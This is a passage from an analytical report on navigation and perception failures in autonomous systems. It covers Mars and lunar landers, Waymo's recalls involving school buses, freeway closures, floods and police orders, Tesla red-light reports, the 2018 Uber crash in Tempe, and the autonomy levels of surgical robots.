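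By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground. An illustrative calculation shows that a gap of some 12 seconds is long enough to matter. If the estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts a small part of Martian gravity, about 0.065 metres per second squared, as sideways acceleration. Without visual correction, the velocity error passes 0.5 metres per second, the design limit for landing, in about eight seconds.

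JPL's most likely explanation is that Ingenuity landed on a slope while moving fast sideways, and that the sudden pitch and roll overloaded the rotor blades until all four snapped. But Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said there was too little information to determine the order of events around the landing. Fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 may have weakened the blades, and they could even have broken just before touchdown.

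It is more certain that a lack of data caused the navigation trouble. The camera was working and its pictures were accurate, but they showed sand with almost nothing to track. Better weighting of the same pictures against the same prediction would not have recovered the velocity, because the pictures held so little information about it. A different sensor or a decision to land somewhere else might have helped. The rover, parked on firm ground, could have waited for instructions, but a helicopter in the air has to land somewhere.

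ispace's second lander, Resilience, also lacked data. It crashed on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) attributed the hard landing to an anomaly in the laser rangefinder. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that the instrument supplied no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up, and that the telemetry showed no fault in the software or the propulsion. When contact ended, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, Resilience was 193 metres above the surface and moving at 42 metres per second. At that speed it was less than five seconds from the ground.

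The same company lost one lander because the software ignored a working rangefinder, and the next because the rangefinder delivered too little data, too late. Fixing the first fault would not prevent the second, and a design that relies more on the rangefinder may be more vulnerable when it fails. A second, independent rangefinder might have saved both landers, but in the first case only if the software had compared the two instruments with each other. If it had tested each one separately against its prediction, it would have judged both faulty.

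There is less evidence from 2026, partly because several landers did not launch. NASA (2026) reported that Voyager Technologies' Griffin had passed a series of critical ground tests by mid-October but had not yet flown. Blue Origin's first Blue Moon lander needed another launcher after the company's New Glenn rocket exploded, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026). China postponed Chang'e-7 and said it could not fly in that year's launch window, according to CBS News' *China postpones Chang'e-7 moon launch as mission fails to meet launch conditions*.

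### How Perseverance found its place on the map

On 18 February 2021 the Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars, which has cliffs, rocks and dune fields that it could not have driven out of. It worked out its position by matching the view below to a map, a method called terrain-relative navigation. The map was made from orbital images and recorded the ground's appearance and elevation.

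*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) describes the matching as two stages. Up to 4,200 metres above the surface, the lander's estimate of its position could be wrong by as much as 3.2 kilometres, so the software first took five large patches from each of three camera images and searched for them on the map. It warped each patch to allow for the lander's viewpoint, then compared it with the map at every possible position to find the best match. Together with the inertial data, these matches removed most of the error. This let the software search a small window of the map for each of up to 150 much smaller patches per image, and feed the matches into a Kalman filter about once a second. The design called for an error of no more than 40 metres after ten seconds.

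Both stages reject outliers, as Hakuto-R's software did, but here each outlier is one landmark among many. If most of the landmarks are consistent with one position and a few are not, the few are probably mismatches. Hakuto-R's software had one altimeter and one prediction, with no third source to show which was wrong.

Once the software had a position, a separate function chose the safest landing spot the craft could still reach. People had used the orbital images to mark the hazards before launch, so the software needed only the craft's position relative to those marks and did not have to recognise a dangerous boulder or dune itself. Bone-milling robots divide the work between people and machine in the same way.

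*Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rover landed 5 metres from the chosen spot, compared with a pre-landing estimate of 33 metres and a requirement of 60. Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022) report the same distance in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. This was only one landing, and luck partly determines the miss distance. In NASA's *Impact Story*, Swati Mohan, who led guidance operations for the mission, puts the chance of a safe landing at Jezero at 80 to 85% without the system and 99% with it. These are engineers' estimates, and one success can't confirm the difference. The position fix is firmer evidence because the team could check it against photographs of where the rover came to rest.

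The system's designers also documented its narrow working conditions. According to Johnson, the Sun had to be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, the ground had to slope less than 15 degrees, and the terrain needed a minimum score for visual variety. Ingenuity's sand ripples would presumably have scored low on visual variety. Perseverance had the advantage of using its system only once, at a place and time of day that people had chosen years ahead, while Ingenuity kept flying over new ground. The engineers also designed the landing sequence to continue without map matching if the cameras found nothing useful.

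Maps are less useful at other destinations. Near the Moon's poles, long shadows move across the surface, so the ground can look quite different from the map. There are no high-resolution images of Jupiter's moon Europa to make a map from, and NASA has worked on combining the camera with other sensors for a possible landing there.

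## Reading what road signals and barriers mean

A map made in advance goes out of date faster on a road than on Mars. A self-driving car can match its surroundings to a detailed map, much as Perseverance did, to identify its lane. But a road crew may have closed that lane with cones an hour ago, and the car then has to work out what the cones mean for it.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has left an unusually detailed public record of how reading road signals and barriers can go wrong. In little more than a year, its cars passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and failed to stop for a flooded road. Each problem led to a recall, which for Waymo means changing software or operating limits and filing a formal report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The reports give Waymo's own account of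 each defect. They are informative but short, and for all three problems Waymo left the box for describing the cause empty.

### From object to rule

To work out from an object which rule applies now, a system has to answer a series of questions. The table shows these questions applied to two invented scenes.

| Step | Traffic lights at a junction | Cones on a freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: what is there? | A red arrow and a green disc | Twelve cones, each with a position |
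| Map: what is the normal layout? | One lane for turning left, one for going straight on | Three lanes, all open |
| Association: which lane does each object apply to? | The red arrow applies to the left lane | Together, the cones cut off the right lane |
| Right of way: who must give way? | Cars turning left must wait | Cars in the right lane must merge and give way to those in the middle |
| Permitted manoeuvres: what may this car do? | In the left lane, stay behind the line | Merge or stop, but not pass between the cones |

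Not every system has a separate component for each step. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering may combine them all, but it still has to produce the same driving.

Association is easy to overlook because people do it without noticing, but it depends on precise geometry. A car can detect a cone correctly and still assign it to the wrong lane. If the car's estimate of the direction to the cone is off by one degree, a cone 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, nearly half the width of a freeway lane.

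Even a system that knows the exact position of every traffic cone has to recognise that a line of cones forms a barrier. Suppose cones stand 20 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane. A system that treats each one as a separate small obstacle will find gaps four times as long as a car. It can steer through one without touching anything and end up among the road workers.

A car can also read the barrier correctly and cross it anyway, because rules and hazards sometimes conflict. In one common design, the planner gives each possible path a penalty for every hazard or broken rule and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose a truck is drifting towards the car. Staying in lane has a penalty of 60 because of the truck, and moving into the closed lane has a penalty of 50, so the car moves. If the system had missed the closure, the closed lane would have had no penalty and the car would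 have made the same move. The two faults look identical from outside, but engineers would fix the first by raising the penalty for entering a closed lane and the second by improving recognition.

### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The bus acts as a moving traffic signal, so no map can show where it will be. In most states, though, oncoming cars don't have to stop if a median separates them from the bus.

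On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then swung right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across its front, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

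Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and cars began to pull away while buses were still loading.

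According to this explanation, the fault was in the right-of-way step. The cars had recognised the bus and its signals well enough to slow or stop, but a rule about making way then overrode the rule about staying stopped. Waymo didn't explain how the new prediction method misjudged a stationary bus, or why the company didn't find the problem in testing before the release.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The fix was meant to stop the software from prioritizing making way over staying stopped for a bus. The formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, followed on 10 December. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from before the fix was complete, and that no collisions had occurred.

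The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations against Waymo between the start of the school year and 1 December, CBS News reported, so at least eight came later than those 12, had another cause, or had not yet been linked to the defect. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law. Waymo hasn't answered this in any of its recall reports.

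NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a different kind of failure, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates accidents but doesn't regulate.) An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on a road without a median. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

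The mistake here came at the first step, detection, when the software referred a question to a human assistant who answered it wrongly. The NTSB had not yet determined why the software needed to refer the question or why the assistant gave that answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. According to Audacy, the board was also looking into an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a bus.

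On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the software fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and one of its aims is to find out what caused the later incidents. The agency marked the total number of incidents confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

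Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. The absence of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody has to record a violation before anyone can issue a citation, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

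### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways began in Phoenix, where its cars drove into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had not recognised the ramp closure signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures.

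On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are two different faults, like those in the example of the drifting truck, and the cars may have had one or both. Waymo didn't name the other hazards, or say how many cars had each fault or whether the cars had detected the cones. Driving between the cones could mean that the cars detected each one but didn't recognise that together they formed a barrier, though this is only an inference from the manoeuvre.

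A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) remembered the car "freaking out" as the lanes merged. That description is consistent with a conflict between hazards, but also with a system that could not tell where the lanes were.

Waymo suspended freeway rides the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, after addressing both faults it had named.

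More incidents followed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. No one was hurt and nothing collided. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited an incident in which three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. (These may be the three from 9 November, although Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November.)

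The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280, where police were driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. By Rivers's account, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way. Cars may normally pass a slow vehicle, but the traffic break closed the whole road behind the police, even though every lane ahead was physically empty.

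The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman told KQED that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions taken in response to the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other US markets but kept operating on ordinary streets (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*).

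On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, along with another over police officers directing traffic. The June recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, but the new freeway recall also includes the sixth. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. It said the defect arises in "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That description is vaguer than the one from June and doesn't identify which step in the chain failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the old faults persisted or a new one led the cars into closed lanes.

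### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on. The water was too deep. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

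The software detected the floodwater and recognised that the road might be impassable, but it failed to rule out driving on. Some uncertainty was unavoidable, because cameras and lidar measure the surface of floodwater much better than its depth, but a careful driver would treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop.

Waymo gave no reason for the software's choice. Its designers may have set a high penalty for stopping on fast roads, where another car might hit a stopped car from behind. This would explain why the recall concerns only such roads, but the report does not confirm it.

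The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. This was an interim measure, and the company was still developing a permanent one when it filed the recall in May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The restrictions had made the cars less likely to encounter a flood without changing how they would respond to one.

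### Tesla's red lights

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) over traffic violations. The software is a level 2 system, so the human driver must watch the road and correct its mistakes. In October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, the early stage of a defect investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars. It had 58 reports of violations with the software in use, 14 of which involved crashes or fires. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. When NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in December 2025, it had about 80 reports and the investigation was still at that stage.

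Tesla's cars show the driver what the software has detected, which gives some evidence, missing from the Waymo filings, of where a fault occurred. Some drivers complained that the display showed the wrong colour for a traffic light, which points to a fault in detection or association. If a car displayed a red light and drove through it anyway, the fault would more likely lie in a later step. This evidence is limited because Tesla uses a large network to go from camera images to driving commands, and the display may not show what determined the steering.

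Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had taken action to fix the problem there. The published account doesn't make clear whether the fix generally improved how the software links lights to lanes or was a local patch that does nothing for a similar junction elsewhere.

The comparison with Waymo doesn't show which company breaks more rules, because a Tesla driver may stop a violation before it happens and many violations go unreported. A Waymo car has nobody in the driving seat to catch a mistake, but the company runs the whole fleet and can search its recordings for similar cases.

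### Why a fix may not cover the next case

A violation such as passing a school bus can have several causes. To stay stopped, the system has to recognise the bus, notice that its signals are active, work out that they apply to its side of the road, and keep other rules from overriding the decision to stop until the signals go off. Waymo's November 2025 fix dealt mainly with the last of these. It could work as intended without helping a car whose remote assistant has wrongly said that the signals are off.

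Fixes also come with conditions that reflect the incidents that prompted them. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break can happen on a freeway with no roadworks, so this improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280. The company can also add planned closures to its maps, but that doesn't help when a crew arrives early or is responding to a crash.

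This explanation fits the number of cars that made the same mistake on the same day. Five cars drove into roadworks on 19 April and seven on 18 May, presumably because they ran identical software and kept meeting much the same arrangement of signs and cones. Human drivers passing the same roadworks don't normally all make the same mistake. When many cars repeat a failure, it is fairly easy to reproduce and fix, but engineers may be tempted to test the fix only on that arrangement and close variants of it, when the next crew may set out its cones differently.

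The fixes may still have helped. The 11 autumn incidents would be a low failure rate if Waymo's cars had passed 100,000 closed lanes in that time, but a high one if they had passed 200. Waymo also expanded its overall service area in California in August, according to Engadget, which may have brought its cars to more roadworks. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate a failure rate. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. Those recordings could show which step went wrong far better than the short descriptions in the recall reports.

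A broader remedy would make the car more cautious whenever its reading of the road is uncertain, even if engineers haven't yet identified the pattern involved. Waymo's June software did a little of this by reducing speed when the car might be in a construction zone. But at the flooded road the car slowed when it needed to stop, and stopping in a live freeway lane can itself cause a crash.

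## Tracking what is hidden and predicting what comes next

The cones and school buses in Waymo's recalls were mostly in plain view. But a driver also needs to account for things that are hidden, like a child behind a parked van, or that haven't happened yet, like a cyclist's turn. A self-driving car has to estimate these from what its sensors have already detected, so its estimates depend heavily on which information its software keeps.

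### Tracks and forecasts

A camera or lidar delivers a new set of detections several times a second but doesn't indicate which detections in successive sets are the same pedestrian. Tracking software links them by first predicting where each object it is already tracking should be now, often with the same kind of filter a lander uses to estimate its altitude. It then matches the new detections to these predictions, mainly by distance, and uses each match to correct the object's estimated position and velocity. If a detection matches no prediction, the software starts a new track.

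When no new detection matches a track, the object may have left, or something may be hiding it. The software usually continues the track for a while on prediction alone, with growing uncertainty. Three seconds after the last sighting, a pedestrian who can walk at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they were seen. If designers delete tracks too early, the car will treat a hidden person as gone, but if they delete them too late, it will brake for people who have already left.

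Ordinary recordings rarely show where a hidden object was, which makes the ability to track hidden objects hard to train or measure. Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021) used synthetic video in *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, because the program that generates a scene stores the position of every object in it. Their network learned to keep estimating where cars and people were while they were completely out of sight.

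The car must also predict where each object will go. A cyclist approaching a junction might go straight on or turn right, and the average of those two paths leads into the street corner. Forecasting software therefore uses the object's recent motion, its type and the lane layout to produce several possible paths, each with a probability.

An object's type can be a misleading guide to how it will move, though. In 2024 Waymo recalled 444 driving systems that could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle, according to the recall notice *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). A towed car follows the truck, whichever way it faces. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the recall to two incidents in Phoenix on the same day in December 2023, which caused minor damage and no injuries.

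Forecasting benchmarks often accept about six predicted paths per object and measure the error of only the one closest to what happened. This can overstate how good the forecasts are. Suppose the software predicts five paths that keep a pedestrian at the kerb on the pavement and one, with a probability of 2%, that crosses the road. If the pedestrian crosses, the software gets an excellent score, but a planner that ignored the 2% path would have driven straight on.

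People also react to one another and to the car. A pedestrian may wait if the car keeps its speed and cross if it slows, so the right forecast depends on what the car is about to do. Researchers have built many networks to learn such interactions, but these do not always predict better than a simple rule. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2020) compared leading networks with a rule that each person continues at their latest speed and direction, and the rule did better on standard recordings of pedestrians. Newer networks have far more data to learn from, so the result may not hold for them, but it shows how much information a person's last few steps contain.

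### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

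| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
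| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

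The car's sensors found Herzberg when she was nearly 110 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then fell back on a default for the new type. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. None of these defaults described someone walking across the road. (The slight loss of speed before the emergency had nothing to do with her, because the car was preparing for a right turn.)

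The software had a category for pedestrians. If it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but it had no built-in expectation that people cross in such places. According to the NTSB, the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for jaywalking.

Her past positions were good evidence of where she was going, however the software classified her. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she walked roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. A forecast that extended her movement in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived.

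The car's stopping distance shows how early it needed that forecast. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, the car needed about 39 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber's software allowed. At that speed it covered 39 metres in just under two seconds, so it could have tracked the pedestrian for more than three and a half seconds and still stopped in time.

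Instead, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or plan another path, and the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

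This one-second delay is hard to defend, but the late forecast probably did more harm. Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase braking force. Within that limit, braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. If the software could have applied its full permitted braking force at once, that speed would have fallen below 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

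The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better still. It was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided a collision in 17 of the 20 simulations. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The car could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

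The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks, including its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works well.

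After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). The arithmetic makes that believable, but Uber made the claim already knowing what the software had to detect. Before the crash, its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

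### An officer's order

Uber's software lost track of Herzberg's movement while its sensors could still detect her. In the crash behind one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls, however, the car's view was blocked, and it needed to retain an instruction.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* uses the company's filing to describe a collision on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

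A Waymo crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) very probably describes the same collision, since the month and circumstances match. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at about ten in the morning. The Waymo car waited for cross traffic to clear and then entered the intersection. Another car, directed by an officer, came in from the side. The Waymo car slowed to give way, but the two collided while it was travelling at 8 mph. No one in either car reported injuries, but both cars needed towing.

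AutoSpies suggests that the car "apparently forgot" the order once the officer was out of sight. That is plausible, but the software might also have retained the order and treated the gap in the traffic as a sign that it no longer applied. Engineers would need to fix the first fault by making the order persist, and the second by changing what counts as the end of the order.

An order to stop stays in force until the officer cancels it or hands control back to the traffic lights, whereas the position of a hidden pedestrian becomes less certain with every second. The car therefore shouldn't delete the order just because the officer has been out of view for five seconds. It shouldn't keep the order indefinitely either, because the officer might leave while a bus blocks the view. The car has to look for signs that the order has ended, such as a wave forward, and perhaps ask a remote assistant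 if it finds none. An empty intersection is only weak evidence that the order has ended, since officers often clear one so that somebody else can use it.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, and The Straits Times reports that the company finished on 6 November. The formal recall followed about two weeks later and, as Rivers notes, appears to cover the entire fleet. Waymo's cars had also set off too early after stopping for school buses, but the company's recall report to NHTSA attributed this to a competing rule about making way rather than a blocked view.

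### The child in Santa Monica

During morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The child had run across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

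Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its model of human driving predicted that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The stopping-distance formula helps with judging this claim. A speed of 17 mph is 7.6 metres per second. With the same reaction time and braking as before, which are assumptions and not Waymo's figures, the car covers 3.8 metres before it starts to brake and 4.1 metres while braking, or 7.9 metres in all. If a child may appear d metres ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

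v = √( a²t² + 2ad ) − at

For a child 5 metres ahead, this gives about 5.6 metres per second, or 12.5 mph. The danger rises steeply above that speed, because the car covers most or all of the distance before its brakes take effect.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if a child appears 5 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 m/s (12.5 mph) | 5.0 m | None; the car just stops |
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 7.9 m | 6.4 m/s (14 mph) |
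| 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 14.6 m | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) |

On the same assumptions, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph before contact has travelled about 7.4 metres since the child came into view and would stop in another half metre. A driver who reached the child at 14 mph after the same distance would have reacted in about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. So a difference of 0.3 seconds is enough to produce the gap that Waymo described, and it is quite plausible that the car reacted that much faster than a person.

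But the human driver in the comparison also seems to be travelling at 17 mph. A person driving at 12.5 mph who reacted in 0.8 seconds would have stopped in about 6.7 metres, before reaching the child. Waymo's figures are evidence that its car responded well once the child was visible, but they don't establish that 17 mph was a suitable speed beforehand, with children about and double-parked cars blocking the view.

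NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency said it would study how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating too. The Straits Times mentioned both investigations on 20 November but reported no outcome from either.

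Waymo has also said, based on 170 million driverless miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Even if that is right, it is an average over all kinds of streets, so a fleet could do very well on most of them and still drive too fast past schools.

### The price of caution

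If 12.5 mph is the safe speed, slowing to it beside every parked vehicle would double the time for a 5-kilometre trip along streets lined with parked cars, from seven and a half minutes at 25 mph to 15. Drivers behind might overtake dangerously, and some passengers would go back to driving themselves. Some risk would also remain, because a child could step out 2 metres ahead, and the car could stop in that distance only from about 6 mph or less.

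Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a child is to appear. Suppose each parked car takes up 6 metres of kerb, so that slowing from 25 to 12.5 mph adds about half a second per parked car. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a child runs out in front of the car once per million parked cars on an ordinary street and once per 10,000 beside a school at drop-off time. Slowing down then adds about 150 hours of driving time for each child who runs out on the ordinary street, and about an hour and a half beside the school.

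Many people would accept even the 150 hours to spare a child an injury. Still, it makes sense to slow down first where the risk is highest. To do that, the car has to recognise those places from cues like the crossing guard and the double-parked cars in Santa Monica.

Besides slowing down, the car can move a metre further from the parked vehicles where the road is wide enough. This gives its sensors a deeper view into the gaps between them, and a child running out at 3 metres per second takes another third of a second to reach the car's path.

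### Reasoning about places out of view

All of these precautions require the software to track which places its sensors can't see. A patch of road can produce no detections because it is empty or because it is hidden, and only the first is a reason to keep going. Mapping software can distinguish the two cases by tracing the line from the sensor to each patch and marking everything behind an obstacle as unknown.

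The planner can handle the unknown areas by assuming that there is a road user at the edge of each, moving towards the car's path at the highest plausible speed. It then chooses only speeds at which the car could stop in time. This guarantees that the car can stop for a hidden road user, provided that the assumed speed is high enough and the sensors work, but the car has to crawl, as in the previous calculation.

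Using probabilities lets the car go faster. Suppose the chance that a child is in a gap between parked cars is 1 in 100. Once the car can see that half of the gap is empty, the chance falls to about 1 in 200. The car can speed up a little as its view improves, and slow down again at the next gap. But the designers must decide how much risk is acceptable, and their estimates may be badly wrong on a street unlike those in their data.

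*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2018) proposed using other drivers' behaviour to infer what is in places an autonomous car can't see. If a driver in the next lane brakes for no visible reason, a pedestrian may be crossing on the far side of that vehicle. The inference is uncertain, since the driver might be looking for a parking space. A steady speed is even weaker evidence that nobody is there, especially if the neighbouring vehicle is another robotaxi running the same software with much the same blocked view.

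## Knowing how far an operation has got: surgical robots

With most surgical robots in hospitals, the surgeon keeps track of the operation. On the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements, so the robot needs no record of which steps are finished. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites the manufacturer's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025.

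Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases in December 2023 and found 49 cleared surgical robots. They placed 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 2 robots could carry out a preprogrammed task, such as removing prostate tissue with a water jet. The level 3 robots could also plan bone milling, prostate biopsies or hair follicle harvesting for the individual patient. Makers had reported machine-learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, and those features did supporting jobs such as steering the camera.

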